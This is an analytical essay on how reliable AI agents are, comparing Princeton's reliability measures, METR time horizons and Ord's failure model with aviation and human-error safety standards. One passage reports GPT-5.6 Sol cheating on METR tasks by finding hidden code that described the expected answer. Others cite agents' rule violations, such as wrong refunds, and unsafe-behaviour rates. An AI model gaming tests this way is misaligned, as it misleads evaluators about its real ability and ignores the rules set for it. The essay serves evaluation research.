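An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so success rates can rise a great deal while consistency stays the same. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate nearly three times as high, 60.3%, but an outcome consistency of only 0.795.

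The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures fit three runs, with 16 successes in 78 attempts for Claude 3 Haiku and 47 in 78 for GPT-5.2. Assuming three runs, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, always completed between one and three, and always failed the other 16 to 18. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks, always completed 12 or 13, and always failed seven or eight. The two models are about equally consistent, but most of Claude 3 Haiku's consistent results are failures, while most of GPT-5.2's are successes.

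Consistency can fall while an agent improves. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score drops from 0.64 to 0, and the score returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. Many of the models in the study are in the middle of this range. GPT-5.5 has a lower outcome consistency than Claude 3 Haiku (0.71 against 0.80), although its failure rate is also lower (29% against 83%).

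Other parts of the overall score do depend on the success rate, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task. If its success rate rises from 20% to 80%, its Brier score improves from 0.35 to 0.83 and its calibration from 0.3 to 0.9, even though its confidence still tells users nothing about which tasks went wrong. Some of the improvement in models' calibration may therefore come from overconfident models succeeding more often. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA.

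Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the overall score rose by 0.15, and about 0.13 of this came from the Brier score. Both models averaged 0.72 on consistency. Robustness had little room to improve because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92.

Safety, which the overall score omits, improved much more. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 did so in 5%. This rate is closer than the overall score to what safety engineers count, because it covers harmful actions rather than every unfinished task. GPT-5.2's violations were almost as serious on average as Claude 3 Haiku's, at 0.63 and 0.70 on a scale where the most serious count as 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models. A 5% violation rate would still rule out unsupervised use wherever a single violation could do serious harm.

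The study's settings may also have hidden some progress in consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not let users change the temperature, so those ran on the providers' defaults. Most of the oldest models in the study ran at zero, and several of the newest did not. If the defaults allow more randomness, newer models would look less consistent than they would under equal conditions.

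### Where the researchers could be wrong

Rabanser and colleagues call their findings tentative and give three reasons why they could be wrong.

The researchers' choice of measures is partly subjective. They reply that they took the four groups from established engineering fields and fixed the list of measures before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it. This guards against choosing measures to fit the results, but it does not settle how to combine them, and a different weighting could make progress look faster or slower. Users may also not want an agent to have every property measured. For example, a brainstorming tool would be useless if it consistently produced the same ideas, and the researchers suggest that users leave out measures that do not suit their purpose.

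Accuracy might also become high enough that reliability no longer matters. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, users may accept the remaining failures even if they are unpredictable. The researchers reply that high-stakes autonomous work needs an estimated three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from this and that solved benchmarks keep being replaced with harder ones.

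The arithmetic supports part of this reply. An agent with an average success rate of a must have an average outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.18 at GPT-5.5's success rate of 71%, so two agents with the same success rate can behave very differently, as Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the aircraft tests. At 99% the minimum is 0.96, which leaves little room for differences in consistency. But the argument about harder benchmarks does not apply to a company that wants an agent for one fixed job, such as changing bookings, because the job stays the same while the models improve.

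Finally, reliability can improve fairly quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. The researchers point out that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't think it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

These models lead to very different forecasts. In the 25 months between the releases of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the overall score rose from 0.69 to 0.84. If it kept rising by the same amount each month, it would reach 1 in a little over two years. But the shortfall from a perfect score also roughly halved, from 0.31 to 0.16. If it kept halving every 25 months, the score would take more than eight years to reach 0.99.

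The same method can be applied to the success rate, the measure used in the estimate of three to five nines. Failures fell from 83% of attempts to 29%, a factor of 2.9. If they kept falling by that factor every 25 months, the success rate would reach 99.9% in about 11 years. This probably overstates the pace on these two benchmarks, because Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new. Two models on two benchmarks are also weak evidence for any trend.

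Rabanser and colleagues list further limitations of their study. The study's two benchmarks cover a narrow part of what agents do in practice. Each was run with only one scaffold, and others, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could give different results. GPT-4o's judgements of rule-breaking may be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use, where a higher setting sometimes gives better results. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, such as web pages with hidden instructions meant to mislead an agent.

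## The view that the gap is closing quickly

The trends in Princeton's results suggest that agents will need about a decade to reach three nines (99.9%) on two benchmarks. People who expect much faster progress usually start from METR's time horizons. The length of task that agents can complete has doubled at a steady rate for years, and they argue that a longer time horizon should also mean fewer failures on tasks of any fixed length. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

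### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

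METR hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each agent then tries every task several times, eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure. METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

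A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also explains that 1,000 one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could each solve one. In a long task, each step depends on the ones before it, as when fixing one fault in a program reveals the next.

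METR also times people who are new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it did. A two-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take an experienced employee only a few minutes.

### Horizons and doubling times so far

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, so at that pace it reached any given length 14 to 18 months after the 50% horizon did.

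Progress has sped up since then. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the 89-day figure may be slightly off. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. That is a doubling about every 110 days, close to the four months that other readings of METR's data give.

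Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, up from about five hours at the time. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If horizons double every four months, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours by about the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend in 2025 and expected agents to reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

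### Toby Ord's model of failure

METR's horizons at 50% and 80% are a long way from engineering targets. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extend them to higher success rates. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate: for each minute of work that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so an agent's 50% horizon is like a half-life. If h is that horizon and t is the length of the task, then

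success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. Likewise, an agent with an even chance of completing a day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

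If an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, the task length it can complete with probability p is ln(1/p)/ln 2 times its 50% horizon, or 0.32 times at 80%. When failures are rare, ln(1/p) is almost equal to the failure rate, so each added nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold. Making up for this takes about 3.3 doublings of the 50% horizon, since 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10.

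The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last three columns show how many months the horizon at each success rate would lag behind the 50% horizon, for three doubling times.

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Lag, doubling every 7 months | Lag, doubling every 4 months | Lag, doubling every 89 days |
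|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 5.2 hours | 11 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 minutes | 43 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds | 66 months | 38 months | 28 months |
| 99.999% | 1/69,300 | 0.8 seconds | 113 months | 64 months | 47 months |

Ord found that his formula fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He compared the curves by eye and left a formal statistical test to others. The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is a quarter to a sixth, which suggests that the hazard rate is not quite constant. For Mythos Preview, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, while METR's figure is 3 hours 6 minutes.

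Ord thinks the pattern may arise because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. That would mean agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. People seem to recover better. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord notes that the higher rate could come from averaging people of different ability.

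If agents got better at recovering, their success rates on long tasks could rise faster than the model predicts. Kwa and colleagues saw some progress of this kind in the records of failed attempts. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model.

### How long each nine takes

Each additional nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. That is about 23 months if horizons double every seven months, 13 months if they double every four months, and 10 months if they double every 89 days. Ord, who used the seven-month figure, estimated about two years.

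For a task of length t much shorter than the agent's 50% horizon h, the failure rate is about 0.69 × t/h, so every doubling of h halves the failures. If h grows exponentially, each nine therefore takes the same time to add. Karpathy's "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work, leads to the same pattern if the work done each year stays constant. He recalls that Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, or 20 to 30 months per nine, and METR's older trend implies a time per nine within that range. The disagreement is over whether agents now add a nine every 10 to 13 months or still need two years or more.

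The Princeton researchers estimate that high-stakes work requires three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). To complete one-hour tasks 99.9% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 693 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours takes 5.4 doublings, which would take 16 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 22 months if it doubles every four months, or 38 months if it doubles every seven. Reaching 99.999% takes 12.1 doublings, or about three to seven years at the same rates.

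If time horizons double every four months, agents would complete one-hour tasks with 99.9% reliability in early 2028 and 99.999% reliability in 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon instead of its 50% horizon delays these dates by only about three months. The larger risk to the projection is that agents may improve more slowly on the easiest tasks than on hard ones, and METR does not measure horizons at 99% because its tasks are too few and too long.

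By Ord's formula, the rise in success rate in Princeton's results, from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, means that the hazard rate fell 5.2-fold in 25 months, or halved every 10.5 months. At that rate, each nine would take about 35 months. It would probably take longer, because Claude 3 Haiku was a small model and starting from it overstates the rate of progress. Princeton's tasks involve web research and airline bookings, so progress outside software may be slower than on METR's tasks.

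### Self-driving cars as a test of the pace

Sceptics often point to self-driving cars, where impressive demonstrations came decades before a product. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986. Waymo gave Karpathy his faultless ride in about 2014 and began removing safety drivers from its cars in 2020, six years later. At 23 months per nine, six years is enough for about three nines, though the dates alone do not show how many Waymo gained.

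Waymo's own published comparisons report fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars than for human drivers, so driverless cars can be at least as safe as people in some conditions. Waymo limits those conditions by driving only on approved streets, using detailed maps that it updates often, and snow was still a problem in late 2025. When the software cannot determine what to do, such as which lane to take, the car can stop and get guidance from a person in a remote centre. Waymo's safety record therefore shows what a company can achieve by choosing easier roads and having people help in difficult cases.

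Most agents in the Princeton tests could not have worked this way, because their confidence ratings on airline bookings gave little sign of when they needed help.

Robotaxi expansion after 2020 was slow. Waymo had about 600 cars in 2020 and about 2,000 in August 2025, although in 2018 it had agreed deals for up to 82,000 vehicles from Jaguar and Chrysler. General Motors' Cruise had 600 test cars in three US states in 2023, but General Motors closed its robotaxi business in December 2024. Cost is part of the reason, since Karpathy thinks Waymo's service is too expensive to run. Cost would hold back software agents much less.

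Rare situations were another obstacle. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in February 2025 that the company's cars meet situations every week or month that a human driver might meet once in a lifetime. An agent that handles millions of requests will also meet rare situations often. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks contains very few of them, so rapid progress on benchmarks may be weak evidence of how well an agent handles them.

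The self-driving record fits the older pace of about two years per nine better than the newer one. But it is a single case, and a poor guide to how quickly developers can improve software they can test thousands of times a day without risking lives.

### Whether progress on software tests carries over to real work

METR's main tasks give clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. Real work is often vaguer, and the people doing it have to judge whether the result is good. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

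Agents' lower performance on real work would matter less if they improved at it equally fast. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there are very different. If real work were always 33 times harder than METR's tasks, the delay would be five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace.

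Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the difference between tests and real work is growing. In September 2026 he read a chart of OpenAI's internal research tasks as showing an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes that stayed flat from January to July. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used newer data to put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. He now says OpenAI's horizon grew from June to October, but much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart.

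Some of this difference comes from how each side measures a task. METR times people new to the work, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert. Naam allows for this and still finds a large difference. He also raises OpenAI's figure to account for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

The strongest reply to the claim of no progress comes from newer figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The paper estimates that, from March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By Ord's formula, the hazard rate nearly halved in those seven months for both groups of tasks. That pace corresponds to a doubling time of about seven and a half months, which is close to METR's older trend and would add a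 nine about every 25 months.

However, the same formula would give an 80% horizon of roughly 50 to 75 minutes in October, three to five times Naam's 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents are getting better at long tasks but still fail many short ones. People who need high reliability depend on the short tasks, so progress in the 50% horizon may overstate how quickly agents are gaining nines of reliability.

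According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI warned that its staff may also have given agents different work as the models improved. The figures understate the agents' progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned which tasks to avoid giving them.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35% of those for starting it and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

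Two other tests found similar limits in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models at the research institute Epoch AI on real tasks from its work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

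METR's experiment was part of an update that also added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding them for correct results, which is hard when a computer can't check the answer. This makes fast progress more likely in work with a clear test of success, such as entering an order correctly, than in work such as choosing a research direction.

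### How well anyone knows the current pace

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using in May 2026, which had too few long tasks to separate the best models. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year.

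Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. It detected these more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model found hidden code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes would credit an agent with work it had not done. Customers would also care about these failures, since the agent ignored the rules of the task to get a result.

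Forecasters can estimate how fast METR's 80% horizon is growing from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam reports that about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Epoch has measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. These rates imply that the horizon doubles every 3.7 to 4.3 months. The estimate assumes that five points still correspond to one doubling for models whose horizons METR cannot measure reliably, and Naam thinks this relationship does not hold for real work.

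The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for mistakes in the human times. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. The time per nine depends on the doubling time and not on the horizon, so most of these errors affect it less than they affect the horizon.

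The pace could also change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-specified tests was already about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. If that carried over to time horizons, each nine would take about half as long. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

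*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have recently gained a lot by spending more computing power on reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards correct results, but that they can't keep increasing this spending so quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, each additional nine of reliability would take about ten months longer.

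## The view that the two kinds of figure cannot be compared directly

Rabanser and colleagues disagree with people who expect faster progress about how soon agents will reach a figure such as 99.9%, but both groups measure agents against it. Others question whether that comparison is valid. If a benchmark score and a safety target describe different quantities, subtracting one from the other gives a number with no clear meaning.

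Xingyu Zhao's *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this case most directly. Zhao writes that a benchmark score summarises how a model did on selected tasks, whereas reliability is the probability that a system will do what its users need, without failing, in future use under stated conditions. Inferring reliability from a benchmark score requires evidence about how people will use the system and which failures matter to them.

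### How a benchmark differs from real use

Software reliability engineers start from an operational profile, a list of the demands a system will meet and how often each will come up. The probability of a dangerous failure on demand (PFD) is then

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is the share of demands of type x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it doesn't. For an agent, whose results vary between attempts, F(x) would be its chance of failing dangerously on x. A benchmark usually counts every kind of failure, and its designers choose the mix of tasks.

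The success rate a user sees depends heavily on their mix of tasks. Zhao cites a test in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's work resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the success rate would be 87%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 59%.

Many benchmarks also include harder tasks than ordinary work does. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. The number of faults found gives little information about how often failures will occur. Adams, who studied nine large IBM software products, found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while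 removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

Zhao doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless for estimating reliability. Testers can include many difficult tasks and then give them less weight in the result. Suppose an agent fails 30% of difficult tasks and 2% of easy ones. Its failure rate would be 16% on a benchmark where half the tasks are difficult, but 3.4% at a company where only 5% of the work is difficult. The correction can also raise the estimated failure rate if real work contains awkward cases that the benchmark leaves out.

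In Zhao's example of a testable claim, a company would accept a customer-support system for billing disputes only if it were 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations ended in a serious failure, such as wrong billing advice or a leak of private account details. The 2.5% is hypothetical, but the claim includes the users, the unit and the severity, which are missing from a benchmark success rate.

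Rabanser and colleagues accept much of this in an appendix. They say the classical definition of reliability does not transfer directly to agents because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list the demands in advance either, because an agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction, and the conditions of use keep changing. They think the field should eventually define failures, demands and conditions for agents, and they offer their own measures as a first step. Their estimate that high-stakes work needs three to five nines has the same weakness, because it covers failures of every severity and doesn't specify the length of a task.

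### Changing the unit

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the unit. Suppose an agent does half-hour tasks one after another and fails 10% of them. At two tasks an hour, it averages 0.2 failures an hour, which is 8.3 orders of magnitude above aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. If only one failure in a hundred is dangerous, it averages 0.002 dangerous failures an hour, and the gap shrinks to 6.3 orders of magnitude.

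The half-hour has to be the agent's own running time, not the human working time that METR uses. If this agent took six minutes per task instead, it would average 0.01 dangerous failures an hour and the gap would be 7 orders of magnitude, even though its work would be no worse.

An agent that has a dangerous failure on one task in 1,000 is at the boundary between levels 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 for failures per demand. But if it gets two tasks an hour, IEC's hourly limits apply, and its rate of 0.002 dangerous failures per hour is 200 times the highest rate allowed at level 1. Over a year of continuous operation, it would cause about 18 dangerous failures.

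### How often a failure is dangerous

The example assumed that one failure in a hundred is dangerous, but few studies measure the share of failures that are dangerous. To show why this share matters, Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that each complete 80% of file-management tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

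*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports much higher shares than one in a hundred, counting only attempts that reached a point where the agent could do harm. A language model acting as judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% of these attempts for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Between 35% and 49% of tasks failed before reaching such a point, for example because the agent could not log in or find its way around a website. These are old models, and the rates do not measure how often ordinary work puts an agent in a risky situation.

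The airline tasks in the Princeton study allow a rough estimate of how often high-severity rule violations occur relative to failures. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) severity, and scored each attempt by its worst violation. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5% of its attempts, with an average severity of 0.63. For that average, between about 26% and 51% of those attempts must have included a high-severity violation, which is 1.3% to 2.5% of all attempts. GPT-5.2 failed about 40% of all attempts, so there was roughly one attempt with a high-severity violation for every 15 to 30 failures.

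For Claude 3 Haiku, the same calculation gives high-severity violations in 26% to 38% of attempts, or one for every two or three failures. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, the failure rate halved, while the rate of high-severity violations fell by a factor of 10 to 30. On this evidence, dangerous failures have declined much faster than failures in general, so the success rate may understate progress in safety. But the evidence is thin, because GPT-5.2's violations occurred in only a handful of attempts, some of which may otherwise have succeeded.

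A 15- to 30-fold reduction is 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, less than the two in the example. Even a high-severity violation in this study may be a wrong refund, which is far less serious than a plane crash.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation target is stricter for one part of a system than it may seem, and it was meant to cover only accidents caused by the aircraft's systems. The FAA traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that about 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. It concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million flight hours.

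Checking this total by adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft proved too laborious, so the authority divided it equally among the assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness reaches the same total from a higher accident rate. It starts from four accidents per ten million hours due to systems and lowers this to less than one to improve on that record.

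One in a billion is therefore one share of a total failure budget, so comparing an agent's whole failure rate with it treats the agent as a single part. The table compares the illustrative agent with other limits.

| Agent's rate (illustrative) | Limit per hour | Distance in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 failures of any kind an hour | 10⁻⁹, one catastrophic failure condition | 8.3 |
| 0.002 dangerous failures an hour | 10⁻⁹, one catastrophic failure condition | 6.3 |
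| 0.002 dangerous failures an hour | 10⁻⁷, all catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems | 4.3 |
| 0.002 dangerous failures an hour | 10⁻⁵, one major failure condition | 2.3 |
| 0.002 dangerous failures an hour | 10⁻³, one minor failure condition | 0.3 |

Which row applies depends on what a dangerous failure does. The agent's rate of dangerous failures is at least 10,000 times too high if they kill people, but only twice the aviation limit if they slightly raise someone's workload.

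The FAA also says the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it uses them only for hazards that engineers can control statistically. It exempts some cabin safety equipment from the calculation because emergency evacuations vary too much for the probabilities to be calculated. For that equipment, it accepts particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. Failure probabilities for an agent that browses the open web are probably also hard to calculate, because the conditions it meets vary so much.

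Rejecting the comparison does not make the standard easier for agents to meet. The British scheme's one-in-a-billion allowance never covered a single failure that could cause a catastrophe by itself, and the FAA still has a rule against such failures. If one mistake by an unsupervised agent could kill people, the agent would break that rule however high its success rate was.

### Layers of protection

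In *When Failure is an Option*, John Downer (2009) explains that engineers achieve very low accident rates through redundancy, in which a second part takes over if the first one fails. They rarely achieve them with one very reliable part. If each of two independent parts has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Downer traces the idea to a 1956 paper by John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes.

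The same multiplication works for layers of different kinds. Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant rises too high once a year. The ordinary control system fails to correct it about one time in ten, the operator who hears the alarm fails to act one time in ten, and an automatic shut-down fails one time in a hundred. All three fail in one of every 10,000 pressure rises, so an accident happens about once in 100 million hours, though no layer is more than 99% reliable. An agent with a 5% failure rate could be one layer in such a system, so it doesn't need to meet the whole system's target by itself.

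The layers multiply only if they fail independently. If the pressure rose because the control system itself had broken, that layer gives no protection and the accident becomes ten times as likely. Even a small shared cause can dominate. If two layers each fail on a share p of demands, and a share β of those failures come from a common cause that defeats both, then

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

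If each fails on 1% of demands and the failures have no common cause, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail together on about 11 in 10,000.

Downer describes several simultaneous failures that engineers had thought practically impossible. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, which had separate pumps, power sources and fluid reservoirs.

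The case closest to AI agents is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The identical backup computer did the same a few milliseconds later. Copies of the same agent can also fail together. Devstral-2 failed all five attempts on 23.8% of its coding tasks, nearly 37 times the share expected if the attempts were independent and had the same average failure rate.

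Redundancy also needs a mechanism to identify which part has failed and switch to another. Downer points out that manufacturers cannot keep backing up this mechanism, because each backup would need a mechanism of its own. For an agent, the step that accepts its answer or passes the case to a person has the same role, and mistakes at that step reach the customer directly.

Some safety engineers go further and argue that reliability is the wrong thing to measure. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise researchers who confuse reliability with safety, noting that accidents can happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact unsafely. Leveson makes the same point in *Engineering a Safer World*. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes her view that "High reliability is neither necessary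 nor sufficient for safety."

Dulac and colleagues consider redundancy and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. They give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They prefer to remove the hazard, or to leave enough slack that someone can correct a mistake in time, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft far apart.

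Capping a customer-service agent's refunds at $50 wouldn't change its success rate, but it would make its worst mistake much cheaper. A benchmark score therefore can't show how safe an agent is without a description of what the agent can do. An agent could also complete every task it is given and still cause harm if someone gave it the wrong task.

### People as the yardstick

The remaining argument is that companies should compare agents with the people who do the work now. Employers do not expect an insurance clerk, for example, to make fewer than one mistake in a billion hours. This is more a common-sense position than any one researcher's theory.

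Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, estimates how often people make mistakes in particular kinds of work. One of its best-known methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), dates from the 1980s. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed it for the US nuclear industry. THERP gives a one in 1,000 chance that someone will miss a step on a short written checklist. The chance rises to one in 20 if they should be following a written procedure but aren't.

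Jeremy Williams's Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) starts from a basic error rate for each type of task. The rate is 16% for a complex task that needs a lot of understanding and skill, 2% for a quick, routine one, and 0.04% for a completely familiar task in a well-designed workplace. These rates correspond to 0.8, 1.7 and 3.4 nines of reliability.

HEART then raises the rate for poor conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier m, and the analyst judges what share a of the full effect applies:

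error rate = basic rate × ((m − 1) × a + 1)

Shortage of time has a multiplier of 11. If the analyst thinks 40% of the full effect applies, the error rate for the quick, routine task rises from 2% to 10%. Both methods depend partly on expert judgement, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors.

The human error rates are per action, while benchmarks score whole tasks, so a fair comparison requires converting both to the same unit. A person who makes an uncorrected mistake on 0.3% of actions would complete 86% of 50-action tasks. An agent that completes 60% of those tasks fails on about 1% of actions, which is two nines of reliability per action.

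Alyssa Vance, in *Humans are very reliable agents*, disputes the idea that people are unreliable. She notes that the US has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, and about ten accidental deaths a year in a military that fires around a billion rounds. Vance argues that benchmarks measure average performance, but that in driving and many other uses an AI system must match how well people avoid the worst outcomes.

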